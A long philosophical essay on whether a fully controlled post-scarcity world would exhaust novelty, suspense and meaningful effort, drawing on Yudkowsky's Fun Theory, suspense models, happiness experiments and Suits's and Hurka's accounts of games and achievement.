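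Compression progress cannot be all that makes learning worthwhile. It doesn't depend on whether the data matter to anyone, and by this measure a woman who forgets everything overnight and works out Morse code again each morning makes full progress every day. *Goldfish Pool Immortality* (2014), an earlier post on Schwitzgebel's blog, describes a goldfish that greets a fish it has known for a hundred years as if they had never met. Anyone who hopes to live for ever as a human being, with a finite brain, is hoping for a rather similar life.

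### Why fast learners finish first

A fixed world holds a fixed amount to learn. If someone needs a million bits to describe it at first and the best possible description takes 100,000, she can shorten hers by at most 900,000 bits. This would take her about twenty-five years at 100 bits a day, while a learner who managed 10,000 bits a day would finish in three months. People who had improved their own minds would therefore exhaust any given subject faster than people do now, and a comfortable, unchanging world might suit them worse than it would suit us.

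But a better mind can also learn things that a slower one never could. Chimpanzees can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore people, but Yudkowsky would bet against anyone training one to solve a Rubik's Cube. He thinks fun lies on the border between the trivial and the impossible. As a person improves, some problems become too easy, and others go from impossible to very hard. Someone who learns ten times as fast but can understand a hundred times as much will take ten times as long to learn it all.

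Yudkowsky thinks the second effect easily outweighs the first. The number of problems a brain of size N can represent grows like 2^N, and he argues that even if the enjoyable ones grew only like N^2, there would be more than anyone could bear to get through at one level of intelligence. He expects people to become cleverer and move on after exploring a tiny fraction of the problems open to them. He says this would be as much tragedy as an improved existence needs for players who like to kill every monster in a computer game before leaving the level. But he doesn't measure how fast the enjoyable problems multiply, and his comparison with chimpanzees provides only two data points.

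People who thought they had nothing left to learn could not be sure, because no general procedure can find the shortest description of every possible set of data. A better model might always exist. This possibility offers little comfort, since they might search for a million years without finding a shorter description.

### A map of fun space

Yudkowsky calls the range of activities that are not boring "fun space", and Ziesche and Yampolskiy tried to map it. They represent each possible mind as a string of symbols, x, and each possible piece of information as another string, y. The function fun(x, y) is true if the mind can turn the information into knowledge and either has never done so before (novelty fun), enjoys the process whether or not it is new (process fun), or both.

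A biologist who finds a new beetle by her usual methods has novelty fun. Euler already knew from Euclid that there are infinitely many primes, but he proved it in a different way, so he could have process fun. Someone watching a 3D film for the first time may have both kinds, and someone washing the dishes has neither. A painting can give process fun on repeated visits because people bring different moods to it.

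Ziesche and Yampolskiy say that potential knowledge is infinite, but that this doesn't mean fun is too. Even with endless minds and endless information, there might be only a finite number of cases in which a mind would find a piece of information fun. They say they cannot prove that fun is infinite, and they think it almost certain that not every human mind has infinite fun available. They also observe that the amount of fun people can access has grown enormously through history, as technology has brought new things to experience and freed people from the work of staying alive.

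An infinite row of trues would not settle the matter, because the table records whether a mind can enjoy a piece of information, but not how much or how often. A man who loved one song and enjoyed every hearing would have endless process fun from a single entry. Peer would get the same from his table legs. Yudkowsky's complaint is about novelty fun, so he needs to show that new entries keep coming and that they remain worth having.

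### The case that there is no end

Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, drew optimism from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. As Dyson summarises it, any finite set of axioms leaves some meaningful mathematical questions unanswered. Mathematicians can settle one of them by adding a new axiom, but others will remain. Dyson hoped that the physical world was inexhaustible in the same way, with new information always coming in and new worlds to explore. In the model of the universe he used, the number of visible galaxies increases roughly with the square of time. Astronomers have since found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, so the number of visible galaxies will eventually fall as distant ones pass out of sight.

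Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?* recalls a 1993 interview in which Dyson argued that physics is plausibly open-ended because its laws are mathematical and mathematics is open-ended. (He said "inconsistent", but Gödel's theorem is about incompleteness.) The inference is weak, because a system with mathematical rules can still be exhausted, as noughts and crosses can. Physics might have a short list of laws that people can finish learning, but they could still spend for ever exploring what follows from those laws, or studying unrelated mathematics.

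Yudkowsky's example of an endless supply of new things to learn is the Busy Beaver problem. A Turing machine is a very simple idealised computer with a fixed number of internal states and a tape to write on. Some of these machines never stop. The problem asks for the most steps that a machine of a given size can take before stopping, if it starts with a blank tape. The answers for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107. The answer for five states, 47,176,870, was still a conjecture when Yudkowsky wrote, and an online collaboration proved it in 2024. No single program can work out the answer for every size, because such a program could be used to tell whether any given machine stops, which Alan Turing proved no program can do. Each larger size therefore seems to bring some new kind of behaviour that no earlier insight covers.

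Yudkowsky calls arguments from Gödel dangerous tools and thinks this one is suggestive at best. Gödel's and Turing's results guarantee that questions will never run out, but most of them may be dreary. One reader asked what use solving the problem for 254 states would be. Another thought that solving one random mathematical problem after another was no better than carving table legs.

Other people are probably a better source of new things to learn than mathematics. A friend who has spent a century learning will have something new to say, and she will keep learning while one is busy elsewhere. The counting argument supports this, because a mind with n bits has no room for a complete model of another mind as large as itself, so nobody could learn everything about an equal. People manage with much less than a complete model, and some couples can finish each other's sentences after thirty years.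 But they still talk to each other, and a civilisation that kept growing would also have strangers to meet. *In Praise of Boredom* extends this to civilisations. Two species that both valued learning might find each other worth visiting, because each would produce art that the other could recognise as skilful but had never seen before.

If a civilisation's energy will eventually run out, it needs only enough novelty to last until then. Dyson claimed that life could go on for ever, but a paper by the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman sharply contradicted him, according to NASA's *Life in the Universe*, a summary of a talk he gave. The dispute depends partly on whether the gaps between a finite system's energy levels stay the same size. Creative Nonfiction's *The Illusion of Immortality in a Physical Universe* explains that if they do, an infinite number of thoughts needs an infinite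 amount of energy, in which case every life is finite.

### The case that it thins out

Yudkowsky also considers how fun space could collapse. There may be only so many insights as deep as the ones in the Rubik's Cube, and people might collect them all, then the shallower ones, until the only excitement left was discovering that 845 times 109 is 92,105. He answers that any list of the deep insights people already know will be finite, and that nobody is entitled to declare it complete. That is true, but it isn't a reason to expect more deep insights.

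There is some reason to expect fewer new things to learn and experience over time, at least within any one subject. Patterns that turn up everywhere save the most bits when used to compress information, and they are also the easiest to notice, so people tend to find them early. In a passage from *Deep Utopia* quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom tells his students that his lectures will probably never be as interesting to them as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one, because they are no longer making such rapid progress in percentage terms. He hopes that their higher level of thinking makes up for this, and he suspects that nostalgia for childhood has more to do with having been looked after.

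The supply of new things to learn could be endless and still thin out. Suppose the first insight in some field is worth one unit, the second a half, the third a third, and so on. The total grows without limit, but after a million insights it has reached only about 14, and the next one is worth about a millionth of the first. If the values fell with the square instead, to a quarter and then a ninth, the total would never reach 2. For a person's day-to-day motivation, the rate matters more than the total. A civilisation could have infinitely much left to learn and still go ten thousand years between interesting discoveries. New fields would help as long as people kept finding ones whose early insights were as valuable as those in the old fields had been.

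One commenter on Schwitzgebel's post argued that expanding a mind wouldn't help beyond a certain point. He thought that someone who had seen every possible picture at 1080p resolution would find nothing meaningfully different at 4K, because every sharper picture is a mosaic of pieces she has already seen. But by the same reasoning, a reader who knows every English word would gain nothing from a new novel. The commenter compared the threshold to the point at which a computer becomes universal, or able in principle to run any program that any other computer can, but a universal computer can still run programs that nobody has tried.

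A comment on *Complex Novelty* raises a more serious worry. If people could copy insights from one brain to another, learning them the slow way would feel like a pretence, and only a discovery new to everyone would count. One person's discovery would then spoil the fun for everyone else. The commenter doubted that the universe contains enough natural problems for everyone, not counting those invented for the sake of a challenge. A population could agree not to copy insights, much as people today avoid reading the last page of a detective story. The commenter would probably not accept that as real discovery, though it may suit people who care more about understanding something than about being first.

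### The kaleidoscope

Bostrom compares life after growth has ended to a kaleidoscope. He grants that such a life would have a sameness at one level but expects inexhaustible richness at others.

An actual kaleidoscope scores poorly on Schmidhuber's measure. If its mirrors make six identical wedges, a child who notices this can describe the whole picture by describing one wedge, which saves about five-sixths of the bits. After that, there is nothing more to learn, because each turn of the tube just produces another random scatter of coloured chips. Most children put the toy down after a few minutes, even though the patterns may never repeat and may always be pretty.

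Fixed rules can still leave people plenty to learn. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet players have been learning from their consequences for centuries. A schoolchild could follow the rules of a five-state Turing machine, but mathematicians took decades to settle which of these machines runs longest before halting. So a civilisation that had stopped growing need not be dull if people could keep improving their understanding of what its fixed rules imply. Bostrom doesn't say in his comparison which kind of rules he has in mind.

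### Perfect play

Chess might not last, and two forum users disagreed about what would be left once players had perfected their games. One of them, who had written a story about a machine that maximises paperclips, rejected Yudkowsky's view that such a machine would settle on its best method and use it for ever. He argued that boredom approximates the best way to decide when to explore. He said that fruit flies and the coast guard search in the same mathematically efficient pattern, and that a cleverer mind would have a better form of boredom. He also argued that if any undecidable problem were relevant to making paperclips, the machine would never run out of interesting mathematics to do.

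The other user replied that variety disappears from games as players approach perfection. When a professional crushes an opponent at Go, the final board tends to be a regular grid of black stones with a few holes in it. Chess endgame tables, which give perfect play for positions with only a few pieces left, show hardly any of the ideas that players love. They are full of baffling moves justified only by a computer's check of every possibility. He pictured the range of strategies as a diamond, with few coherent ways to play for beginners, many for middling players, and one or a handful for the best. He thought a machine could usually ignore undecidable problems or work around them.

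They also argued about speedruns, in which players finish a video game as fast as possible. The first user enjoyed watching them. The second noted that players can finish *Elden Ring*, a game designed to give experts hours of difficulty, in under seven minutes by running through a few doors and twitching on the spot. He said that working out such a route is interesting once, but the route is then repeated quadrillions of times. He expected the same of any universe under pressure to be efficient, because simple, fast replicators tend to beat clever ones that have to spend resources on thinking. The first user conceded that a machine with a shortcut to unlimited paperclips would be much less interesting, but thought that one surrounded by intelligent rivals would have to stay intelligent.

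The endgame tables are good evidence that perfect play can be unintelligible, which is different from being dull. To a human player, much of a table looks like the coin-tossing light, with plenty of information and little to learn. But players can understand some of it through study. The English grandmaster John Nunn wrote three books in the 1990s based largely on what he found in such tables. A better player may see a pattern where another sees noise, so people whose minds kept improving might learn more from the tables than Nunn did.

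The diamond narrows at the top because the players have to win. In a fully controlled universe nobody would have to play the best move, so people could leave the top to machines and stay in the broad middle, where there are many good ways to play. The second user himself said that complex strategies survive only with intervention, design and some slack, all of which the builders of such a universe could provide.

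Whether an optimised universe would look the same everywhere therefore depends on what its builders wanted. It probably would if they wanted as many paperclips as possible. But identical surroundings would be a poor way to keep people learning, so the places where people spent their time would need to vary, even if all the power stations were the same.

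## What is lost when outcomes can be predicted

People can leave the best chess moves to machines and keep playing each other, but a machine may still be able to predict who will win. In his Astral Codex Ten review, Alexander considers weightlifting. A lifter's success depends on her biology and training, and he thinks the sport stays exciting because nobody fully understands either. An unknown lifter may turn out to be gifted, or someone may find a better routine. He then imagines that scientists completely understand both biology and training, and a computer can use a lifter's genes and training plan to predict, without error, the weight she will lift in a year or two. A few people with one-in-a-hundred-thousand genes would compete to follow the perfect plan most exactly. If one missed a session for his mother's funeral, a rival would win gold. Alexander asks whether this would still be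 a sport.

If a computer predicted the winner of a weightlifting competition, the winner would still have to lift the weight, which would take the same strength and years of training. Engineers know before a bridge opens that it will carry its traffic, and people don't think less of them for it. If an achievement is something difficult that a person does through effort and skill, a gold medal is as much of an achievement with the prediction as without it.

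Some of what people get from lifting depends on not knowing the outcome in advance. A man who enters his first competition to find out whether he is any good could have been told at birth. Fischer's climber, who went up Mount Whitney to prove that she could, might have accepted a prediction instead. Nobody would have an undiscovered gift, and lifters without one could no longer hope they did. Each lifter would suffer these losses once, on the day the computer reports, but the crowd would lose something at every competition.

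Alexander also imagines athletes with robot bodies, where the richest competitor wins by buying the best body. People would doubt that the winner deserved the credit even if the bodies broke down at random and nobody could predict the result, so this complaint isn't really about prediction.

Prediction threatens achievement when somebody acts on it. *Free to Optimize*, another of Yudkowsky's Fun Theory essays, describes an AI that is meant to ensure you make at least a million dollars. It forecasts that you will make $999,750 if left to yourself, so it gives you $250. Although by one reckoning you earned 99.975% of the money, your work made no difference to whether you reached a million, because the AI would have given you the full amount if you had done nothing. The top-up causes the problem, since if the AI had made the same forecast and given you nothing, everything you earned would have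 depended on you.

### How much suspense a forecast leaves

The economists Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, offer a way to measure what the crowd loses. They consider a spectator whose beliefs about the result move as a match goes on. A moment has suspense if she expects her beliefs to move a lot in the next moment, as when a footballer steps up to take a free kick. It has surprise if they have just moved a lot, as when someone scores the winner from sixty yards in the final minute. If p is the probability she gives to a home win:

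suspense now = expected value of (next p − present p)²

surprise now = (present p − previous p)²

What she feels rises with these quantities, but less than proportionally. In the simplest version of the model it rises with the square root.

A spectator who judges the evidence correctly cannot expect her belief to move in one direction rather than the other. If she thought the next ten minutes would, on average, leave her more confident in the home side, she should be more confident already. Her successive changes of belief are therefore uncorrelated, and their expected squares add up to the expected square of the total change. By the end she knows the result, so her belief has gone from p to 1, which happens with probability p, or from p to 0, which happens with probability 1 − p. The expected square of the total change is:

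p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

However the match unfolds, the expected sum of squared changes cannot exceed this figure, and it falls short only if she never learns the result. Ely and colleagues call it a "budget of variance". (They add up the changes for every possible outcome, which doubles the figures for a two-way result and leaves the comparisons as they are.)

An even match has a budget of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Alexander's baseball game, in which the Red Sox have a 78.6% chance, has 0.168, and a match with a 99.9% favourite has 0.001. After taking square roots, the baseball game can offer about 82% as much felt suspense as an even match, and the near-certain match about 6%. A good forecast clearly would not ruin baseball, and Alexander says it would be no worse than having a statistician publish the odds. The serious loss occurs when the outcome is nearly certain, as it is for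 his weightlifters.

Suppose fans think a match is even, and at breakfast a computer announces that the home side has either a 99.9% or a 0.1% chance of winning. The announcement moves their belief by 0.499, which is 0.249 when squared. The squared changes in belief during the match itself can then be expected to total only about 0.001. Since nearly all the change now comes at breakfast, fans might learn to gather for the announcement instead. For weightlifters, the announcement could come when they are babies, before anyone cares about the result.

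Revealing an outcome all at once also creates the least suspense. Feelings rise less than proportionally with the amount of uncertainty resolved, so revealing the result of an even match in a hundred small steps can create ten times as much suspense as revealing it in one. The model therefore implies that spoilers reduce suspense. Ely told Dubner, in *How to Create Suspense*, that the ability to change someone's beliefs is a scarce resource that entertainers have to use sparingly.

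There is some evidence that audiences respond to these quantities. In *Unscripted drama*, Forrest, Tena and colleagues (2019) modelled television audiences for English Premier League matches minute by minute, using nearly 50,000 observations. They found that suspense, surprise and what they call shock, the gap between the pre-match and current odds, partly drove demand. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) tested the definition of suspense with a task resembling blackjack, and the results supported it.

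People may not want suspense in every part of life. Ely and colleagues note that someone waiting for the outcome of surgery doesn't want to be entertained, and that someone who doesn't care about a result feels little suspense. They also mention economic models in which people prefer to learn everything at once. Most people would be fairly happy in a world that could tell patients their results beforehand and keep football uncertain.

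### Whether expected pleasures are weaker

If people enjoy a good result less when they expect it, participants as well as spectators lose something when outcomes are predictable. In *Decision Affect Theory*, Mellers, Schwartz and colleagues (1997) showed 67 Berkeley students a series of gambles as pie charts. A spinning pointer determined each result, which the students rated from 50 (extremely elated) to −50 (extremely disappointed). A win of $56.70 averaged 46 when the chance of winning had been 9%, and 36 when it had been 94%. Losses also drew stronger reactions when they were unlikely, averaging −45, compared with −35 when they were likely. An unexpected win of $5.40 pleased the students more than an expected win of $9.70.

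The researchers explain the pattern with a formula. Slightly simplified, it says:

feeling = a + b × [value of the result + elation × (1 − s)]

Here s is how probable the person felt the result to be, elation comes from comparing the result with what she would otherwise have got, and a and b are constants. The elation shrinks as s rises, and at certainty only the value of the result remains. The students reacted to a 94% chance as if it were about 64%, so they were far from feeling certain. Putting s = 1 into the fitted formula gives a rating of about 21 for the $56.70. Nobody in the experiment faced a certain win, so this is an extrapolation. If it holds, full foreknowledge would remove more than half the pleasure of an unlikely win at the moment of winning.

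Control might do as much harm as prediction. In a second experiment, 47 people rated an $8 win 26 on average when the alternative had been losing $32, and 0 when it had been winning $32. If part of the pleasure of a good result is relief that it wasn't much worse, people who have eliminated the worse results will feel less of that pleasure.

The same effects appear when results depend on skill. *Surprise* (Mellers, Fincher and colleagues, 2013) describes amateur basketball players who judged their chances before each shot, and students who rated their confidence in each answer at a spelling contest. Both groups felt unexpected successes and failures more strongly than expected ones. The paper also describes psychology students taking a midterm exam. Before the exam 61% expected an A, but right after it only 24% did, which turned out to be about right. The average grade was a B, and the students'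 average feeling about their grades was −1.43 on a scale from −8 to 8. As grades became more surprising, the pain of a bad one grew faster than the pleasure of a good one, so these students would probably have been happier with a better forecast.

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, looked at how such moments add up. They put 26 people in a brain scanner and gave each of them 150 choices between a certain sum and a gamble. After every two or three choices the volunteers moved a slider to show how happy they were. They finished richer than they had started but no happier. This equation accounted for about half of the movement in their ratings:

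happiness = baseline + w1 × certain rewards + w2 × expected winnings + w3 × prediction errors

A prediction error is the difference between what a gamble paid and what it would pay on average. Each term is a running total that gives older events less weight, so a reward from five rounds ago counted 8% as much as one just received. All three weights were positive, and prediction errors counted for more than expected winnings. The pattern held among 18,420 people who played a version on their phones. FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records a preregistered 2021 replication that mostly confirmed it. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* also found that prediction errors had more weight than expectations in several other groups.

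Rutledge and colleagues conclude that moment-to-moment happiness reflects whether things are going better than expected, rather than how well they are going. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) extends the idea to artificial agents that learn from rewards, defining an agent's happiness as the difference between what it gets and what it expected. By that definition, an agent whose expectations were always exactly right would never be happy or unhappy.

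The human equation has no such consequence. If someone's expectations are correct, her prediction errors average zero, because the gambles that pay more than she expected balance the ones that pay less. Over a long run, her average happiness therefore depends only on the baseline, the certain rewards and the expected winnings. In another version of the experiment, with 21 people, half the gambles ended with a message that the outcome had been added to the total, without revealing what it was. Higher expectations still raised happiness in those gambles. According to the equation, perfect forecasts would flatten a person's highs and lows without lowering her average happiness. A short experiment with small sums of money is limited evidence for this, and the researchers themselves suggest that people would adapt to a lasting change in their rewards.

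Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, offer a reason to care about the highs and lows anyway. Their 75 subjects chose repeatedly between two cars, one of which was more likely to win, and the size of the prize did not depend on the chance of winning. Subjects' happiness depended on how unexpected a win was, which helped them learn which car to pick, but not on how unexpected the size of the prize was. If people enjoy good surprises partly because they learn from them, as the idea of compression progress would suggest, a fully predicted result loses that part of its appeal.

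People often like being right, too. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* notes that studies of perception clearly link successful prediction with pleasant feelings, which seems to contradict the gambling result. The two findings are compatible because an unexpectedly large prize is good news, whereas failing to make out what one is looking at has no such benefit.

Stories are the most familiar case of people enjoying what they can predict. Christenfeld and Leavitt reported in 2011 that readers prefer to know the ending. Ely and colleagues are sceptical because the result appeared only when the experimenters announced the spoiler, not when they worked it into the text. Readers may therefore have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted. Still, people do rewatch films they know. One of Yudkowsky's readers has seen some favourites a dozen times and pretends while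 watching to be someone who hasn't. Another thinks a story is lame if knowing the ending spoils it.

Anticipation has its own pleasures. Someone who hears in March about a holiday in August may get less pleasure from surprise when August comes, but she has had five months to look forward to it. In the gambling experiments, some happiness came from expectations alone, but this is only a hint of the effect because the gambles paid out within seconds.

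### How far prediction could go

Suppose a computer tells a woman in a café that she is about to order tea, and she orders coffee because she is determined to prove the prediction wrong. If it had said coffee, she would have ordered tea. A computer with enough information about her could predict both reactions, and it could seal the right answer in an envelope for her to open afterwards. But however powerful it was, it could not tell her the right answer beforehand, because she would order the other drink.

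Defiance works only when a person is able to do otherwise. If a computer correctly predicts that a lifter will never lift more than 180 kg because that is her physical limit, she cannot defy the forecast by lifting 190. The computer can also account for milder reactions. Another lifter might manage 200 kg if the forecast were zero, but lift 100 grams less for each kilo the forecast rises. A forecast of 200 kg would be wrong, because she would then lift only 180, but a forecast of 181.8 kg would be correct.

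Some processes also seem to have no shortcut for predicting them. Turing's result rules out a general method for predicting what programs will do, and for many particular programs the only known way to find out is to run them. If people are like that, an exact forecast of a football match would require simulating the whole match, with players detailed enough to tire and lose their tempers. Those players might also feel the suspense, in which case the simulation would be closer to holding the match early than to predicting it.

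Even if the only way to predict a match is to simulate every step of it, a fast enough computer could do that in a second on Friday night and know Saturday's result. Without a shortcut, though, it could not predict a system as large and fast as itself ahead of time. A civilisation might therefore never foresee the future of its own biggest machines, even though it could know the score of every match its people play.

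### What the system knows and what people know

Spectators feel suspense because they themselves don't know the outcome. Ely and colleagues apply the same model to a presidential primary, where the result doesn't exist until people vote, and to a game show, where the contents of the contestant's suitcase are already fixed. The contestant can be just as nervous as the candidate, even if someone backstage packed the suitcase. People in a fully controlled universe could likewise feel suspense if the system running it didn't reveal results in advance.

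People could also choose not to ask for a prediction. Many already do something similar when they record a match and avoid the news until they have watched it. This takes some care, because even asking a friend whether the match was exciting can reveal something about the result. If she says yes, the favourites probably didn't win easily.

Weightlifters would find it harder to ignore the forecast, because it is useful to them. A lifter who consults the computer can compare training plans and get ahead of those who refuse, so the refusers would need an enforceable rule against looking. Alexander wonders whether people who regretted knowing the secrets of the sport could have them erased, then live in randomly selected bodies somewhere nobody understood genetics or training. There they could only lift and hope to do well.

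### Pleasant surprises

Yudkowsky suggests that people should know good things are coming without knowing which. *Justified Expectation of Pleasant Surprises*, a Fun Theory essay from January 2009, compares two worlds in which the same happy events occur. In the first, people hear about each event long in advance. In the second, they find out when it happens, and their elders refuse to discuss certain aspects of growing up. The second world seems more alive to Yudkowsky because a person there would want to stay alive to find out what happens next. He also suspects that people underestimate how much vague hope helps them.

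The title is puzzling because someone who correctly expects surprises of a certain value will, on average, get that value, and by the gambling researchers' measure her delights and let-downs will cancel out. She could be better off than she expected every time only if she never learned to expect it.

The proposal works better if she is unsure which good thing is coming, rather than how good it will be. Suppose a friend has arranged one of ten treats for Friday, all equally likely and equally welcome. If we sum over all the outcomes, as Ely and colleagues do, her uncertainty is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a fan watching an evenly matched football game. None of her possible outcomes is bad. But the model predicts little suspense unless she cares which treat it is, as a child cares what is in a wrapped present.

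Yudkowsky had been thinking of computer games that show players at the start every ability their characters could acquire later. Several game designers among his readers defended this design. They argued that if players can acquire only some of the abilities and can't change their minds, hiding the later ones makes them choose blindly and then regret it. One reader compared it to going to college without seeing the graduation requirements. Yudkowsky answered that the real problem was games with permanent choices and a single correct path, and that a better game would let players do well in several ways, so that surprises would be safe. Another reader imagined a bonus ability that would suit a character built in any way.

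Both sides could accept surprises that no decision depends on. A woman choosing a career needs to know what it will involve, but she may be glad not to know who will come to her two-hundredth birthday party.

Another reader rejected the proposal outright and would choose the first world. This reader thought that holding things back to make them more enjoyable later creates artificial scarcity and only a substitute for fun. People already have plenty to discover without anyone hiding it, and they can learn some things only from experience, however much others tell them. If a demon offered a complete guide to the reader's life, the reader would aspire to the demon's abilities and ask where the guide to the demon's life was.

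This is a good answer while there are still real discoveries to make. It is weaker once machines know nearly everything people could find out, because then most of the remaining secrets are ones somebody is choosing to keep. Whether that is objectionable seems to depend on who chooses. A woman who asks her friends not to tell her what they have planned loses nothing she wanted, but the young people in Yudkowsky's second world never asked their elders to keep quiet.

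Anyone who arranges surprises for other people must accept some dull results. Ely and colleagues work out the most surprising way to reveal, in three steps, which of two equally likely outcomes will happen. The probability the audience gives one outcome first moves from a half to a quarter or three-quarters. It then either returns to a half or moves to certainty, and the last step removes any remaining doubt. Half the time, the audience knows the answer after the second step and gets half as much surprise as it would have from the longer route. If a designer dropped those shorter versions, every early lead would be followed by a return to even odds, and the audience would stop taking leads seriously. A sports channel that shows only matches with great comebacks has the same problem.

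If the builders of a fully controlled universe promised everyone a delightful surprise each week and always kept the promise, anyone who hadn't had one by Sunday morning would know it was coming that day. The builders would do better to leave some weeks without a surprise.

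## Effort and games when nothing needs to be done

Most of what people do all day has a purpose, and in a fully controlled universe many of those purposes would disappear. Bostrom told Greenberg that practical necessities, such as earning the rent and brushing one's teeth, give a life its shape, much as an exoskeleton holds the soft parts of an insect together. He wonders what would become of people if they no longer had to do anything.

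### From shallow to deep redundancy

If machines took over only paid work, human effort would be redundant in the shallow sense. A woman who lost her job to a machine would still have to run if she wanted to be fit, and study if she wanted to speak Italian. According to Hammerton's review, Bostrom considers this problem relatively superficial. He thinks a culture could educate people for leisure by encouraging hobbies, sport, conversation and a love of nature and the arts, and he gives examples of past cultures that did something similar.

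Redundancy becomes deep when machines can also give people what they now have to develop in themselves, such as fitness or language skills. Overnight exercise would spare the woman her run, and she could have Italian written into her brain, which Bostrom examines in a handout. Her friends might not need her either. Greenberg told Bostrom that one of his own friends still prefers discussing her problems with him rather than with an AI, but that he found it a little scary to think she might prefer the AI by next year.

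This argument covers only what people do to get a result. A man who runs because he likes cold mornings has lost nothing. But motives are usually mixed. Even though he likes cold mornings, he might have stayed in bed on most of them if he hadn't been worried about his heart.

Agatonović (2025) objects that Bostrom overlooks how closely meaning and value in human life are tied to work. If "work" means a job, the many people who enjoy their retirement count against the objection. If it means making things with effort and skill, machines need not end it. Karl Marx expected that people would still want productive work after they had overcome scarcity and would do it for its own sake, which the philosopher Bernard Suits would have called playing a game.

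### Suits's definition

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Suits defended Aesop's grasshopper, which played all summer while the ant worked and had nothing to eat in winter. He first had to explain what playing a game is. Ludwig Wittgenstein had used "game" as his main example of a word that can't be defined by listing what all its instances share, but Suits thought he could define it. Climbing Everest fits every part of his definition.

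The climber's goal is to stand on the summit. Suits calls this the prelusory goal, from the Latin word for play, because people can describe it and reach it without playing anything. In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) quotes, he contrasts it with winning, which nobody can describe without referring to the game. The climber also follows rules that forbid the easiest ways of reaching the summit. A test pilot landed a helicopter on Everest in 2005, but nobody would say he had climbed it. The rules leave her with worse means, such as ropes and her own legs, though she can use these as efficiently as she likes and will look for the best route. She accepts the rules because without them there would be no climb.

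The last part of Suits's definition rules out people who struggle because they have no choice. A farmer who harvests by hand only because he can't afford a machine is using an inefficient method, but he isn't playing a game. A professional golfer who cares only about the money is playing one, because he accepts the rules in order to play golf, even if he plays golf only to get paid. Suits also defined playing a game more briefly as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

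### A utopia of games

Suits then imagined a utopia in which machines grant every wish as soon as someone thinks of it, and claimed that its people would spend their lives playing games. According to Yorke's *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay* (2019), they would have to, because games would be the only thing keeping them from boredom once they had nothing useful to do.

The claim is less strange than it sounds, because Suits defines games broadly. One of his utopians builds houses by carpentry, although he could order them by telepathy, because carpentry takes more skill. His goal is a house, he has ruled out the easy way of getting one, and he accepts this restriction for the sake of the carpentry. Likewise, the woman who practises her cello suite by hand is playing a game in Suits's sense.

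But this also makes the claim less informative. If nobody needs any result, then anyone who works towards one is overcoming an unnecessary obstacle by choice, more or less by definition. Suits can conclude that whatever effort people make will be play, but he can't conclude that they will make any. Games would not fill the whole day, either. Two friends who talk all evening have no goal that a machine could reach faster. (Suits thought that art would disappear too, for separate reasons.)

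Victories would still be scarce, because two runners can't both win the same race. In unpublished papers that Yorke studied, Suits therefore called cheating a kind of theft, since it takes something the other players have worked for. He thought spoilsports were worse because they destroy the game, which a cheat has to keep going in order to profit from it. Because people in such a world would live by games, Suits compared destroying one to murder.

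### Why difficulty might be worth something

Suits's definition doesn't explain why anyone should admire a person for overcoming obstacles she could have avoided. The philosopher Thomas Hurka addresses this in a 2006 exchange, *Games and the Good*, where he argues that difficult activities are good in themselves. Tying a shoelace is not an achievement for most people, but it is for someone whose disability makes it hard. Building a successful business is a greater achievement than making one sale. Hurka thinks difficulty explains most of these differences.

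Hurka's second argument starts from the experience machine, an imaginary device from the philosopher Robert Nozick that gives people any experience they like while they float in a tank. Someone inside might believe she was climbing Everest or curing cancer. Hurka thinks her life would lack the connection with reality that people normally have through knowledge, which makes their beliefs match the world, and achievement, which makes the world match their aims. He thinks knowledge is best when one truth explains many others, and achievement is best when people reach one goal by way of many others.

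He illustrates this with a simple scoring system. Each goal a person achieves, other than by luck, counts for one unit, plus one more for every goal she achieved as a means to it. Suppose the cellist wants to perform her suite for some friends. She first has to master the fast movements and the slow ones, and each of these requires her to learn two techniques. The four techniques score one unit each, the two sets of movements score three each, and the performance scores seven:

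4 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 7 = 17

Seven unrelated errands would score only 7. If a broken string kept her from performing, she would still keep the 10 units for what she had already mastered. If she had the whole suite written into her brain, the performance would score 1.

On Hurka's account, somebody can therefore achieve what a machine would have provided on request, because her score depends on how she reached the goal. It stays at 17 however many easier ways she turned down. The performance also doesn't have to be useful to anyone. Hurka adds that if difficulty is good, loving it for its own sake is a further good, and people who had no other reason to play would have plenty of that love.

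Hurka admits that the scoring is artificial. The total depends on how finely the task is divided, and a sufficiently complicated tax return could score higher than the Olympic 100 metres. Hurka can deduct points for subgoals of the same kind, which would lower the scores of some tax returns. He concedes that his account doesn't cover brute strength, and that he doesn't know why people admire weightlifters more than the winners of pie-eating contests.

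Difficulty also depends on the player. People who could redesign their bodies might take up sports that involve flying or deep-sea swimming. But Yorke notes that existing sports work well because their rules suit ordinary human bodies, so unlimited redesign could spoil those sports. Players would have to agree on what sort of body to use.

Hurka doesn't think games are the best thing in life. Suppose one person liberates a country from oppression and another wins a chess tournament, and both tasks are equally complex. Hurka thinks the first achievement is better, even apart from the good it does other people, because its goal was worth achieving. He admires Garry Kasparov, but he admires Nelson Mandela more. In Suits's utopia, people could play at farming or medicine by doing everything that farmers and doctors do now, but they would not be feeding or curing anyone who would otherwise go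 hungry or stay sick. Utopia would therefore lack one real good. Hurka compares this good to compassion for real suffering, which the best possible world couldn't contain either. He allows that utopia could still be better on balance than any world in which people can do useful work.

This seems only partly right to me, since a doctor would gladly lose that good if it meant her patients never fell ill.

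 Few doctors would want the illness back so that they could be useful.

Tasioulas argues in his half of the exchange that the main good in games is play rather than achievement. In *Defending Games*, Thi Nguyen replies that games can be valuable in several ways, and that they are distinctive because their value lies in the struggle against obstacles. The struggle may be valuable as an achievement, but it may also keep people fit, teach them something or give them an experience of beauty. Hurka (2022) agrees that games provide experiences of beauty, but doubts that these account for as much of their value as difficult achievement does. People with nothing else to do would have more reason to spend an evening on a lazy game of cards with old friends if the main good in games is play rather than achievement.

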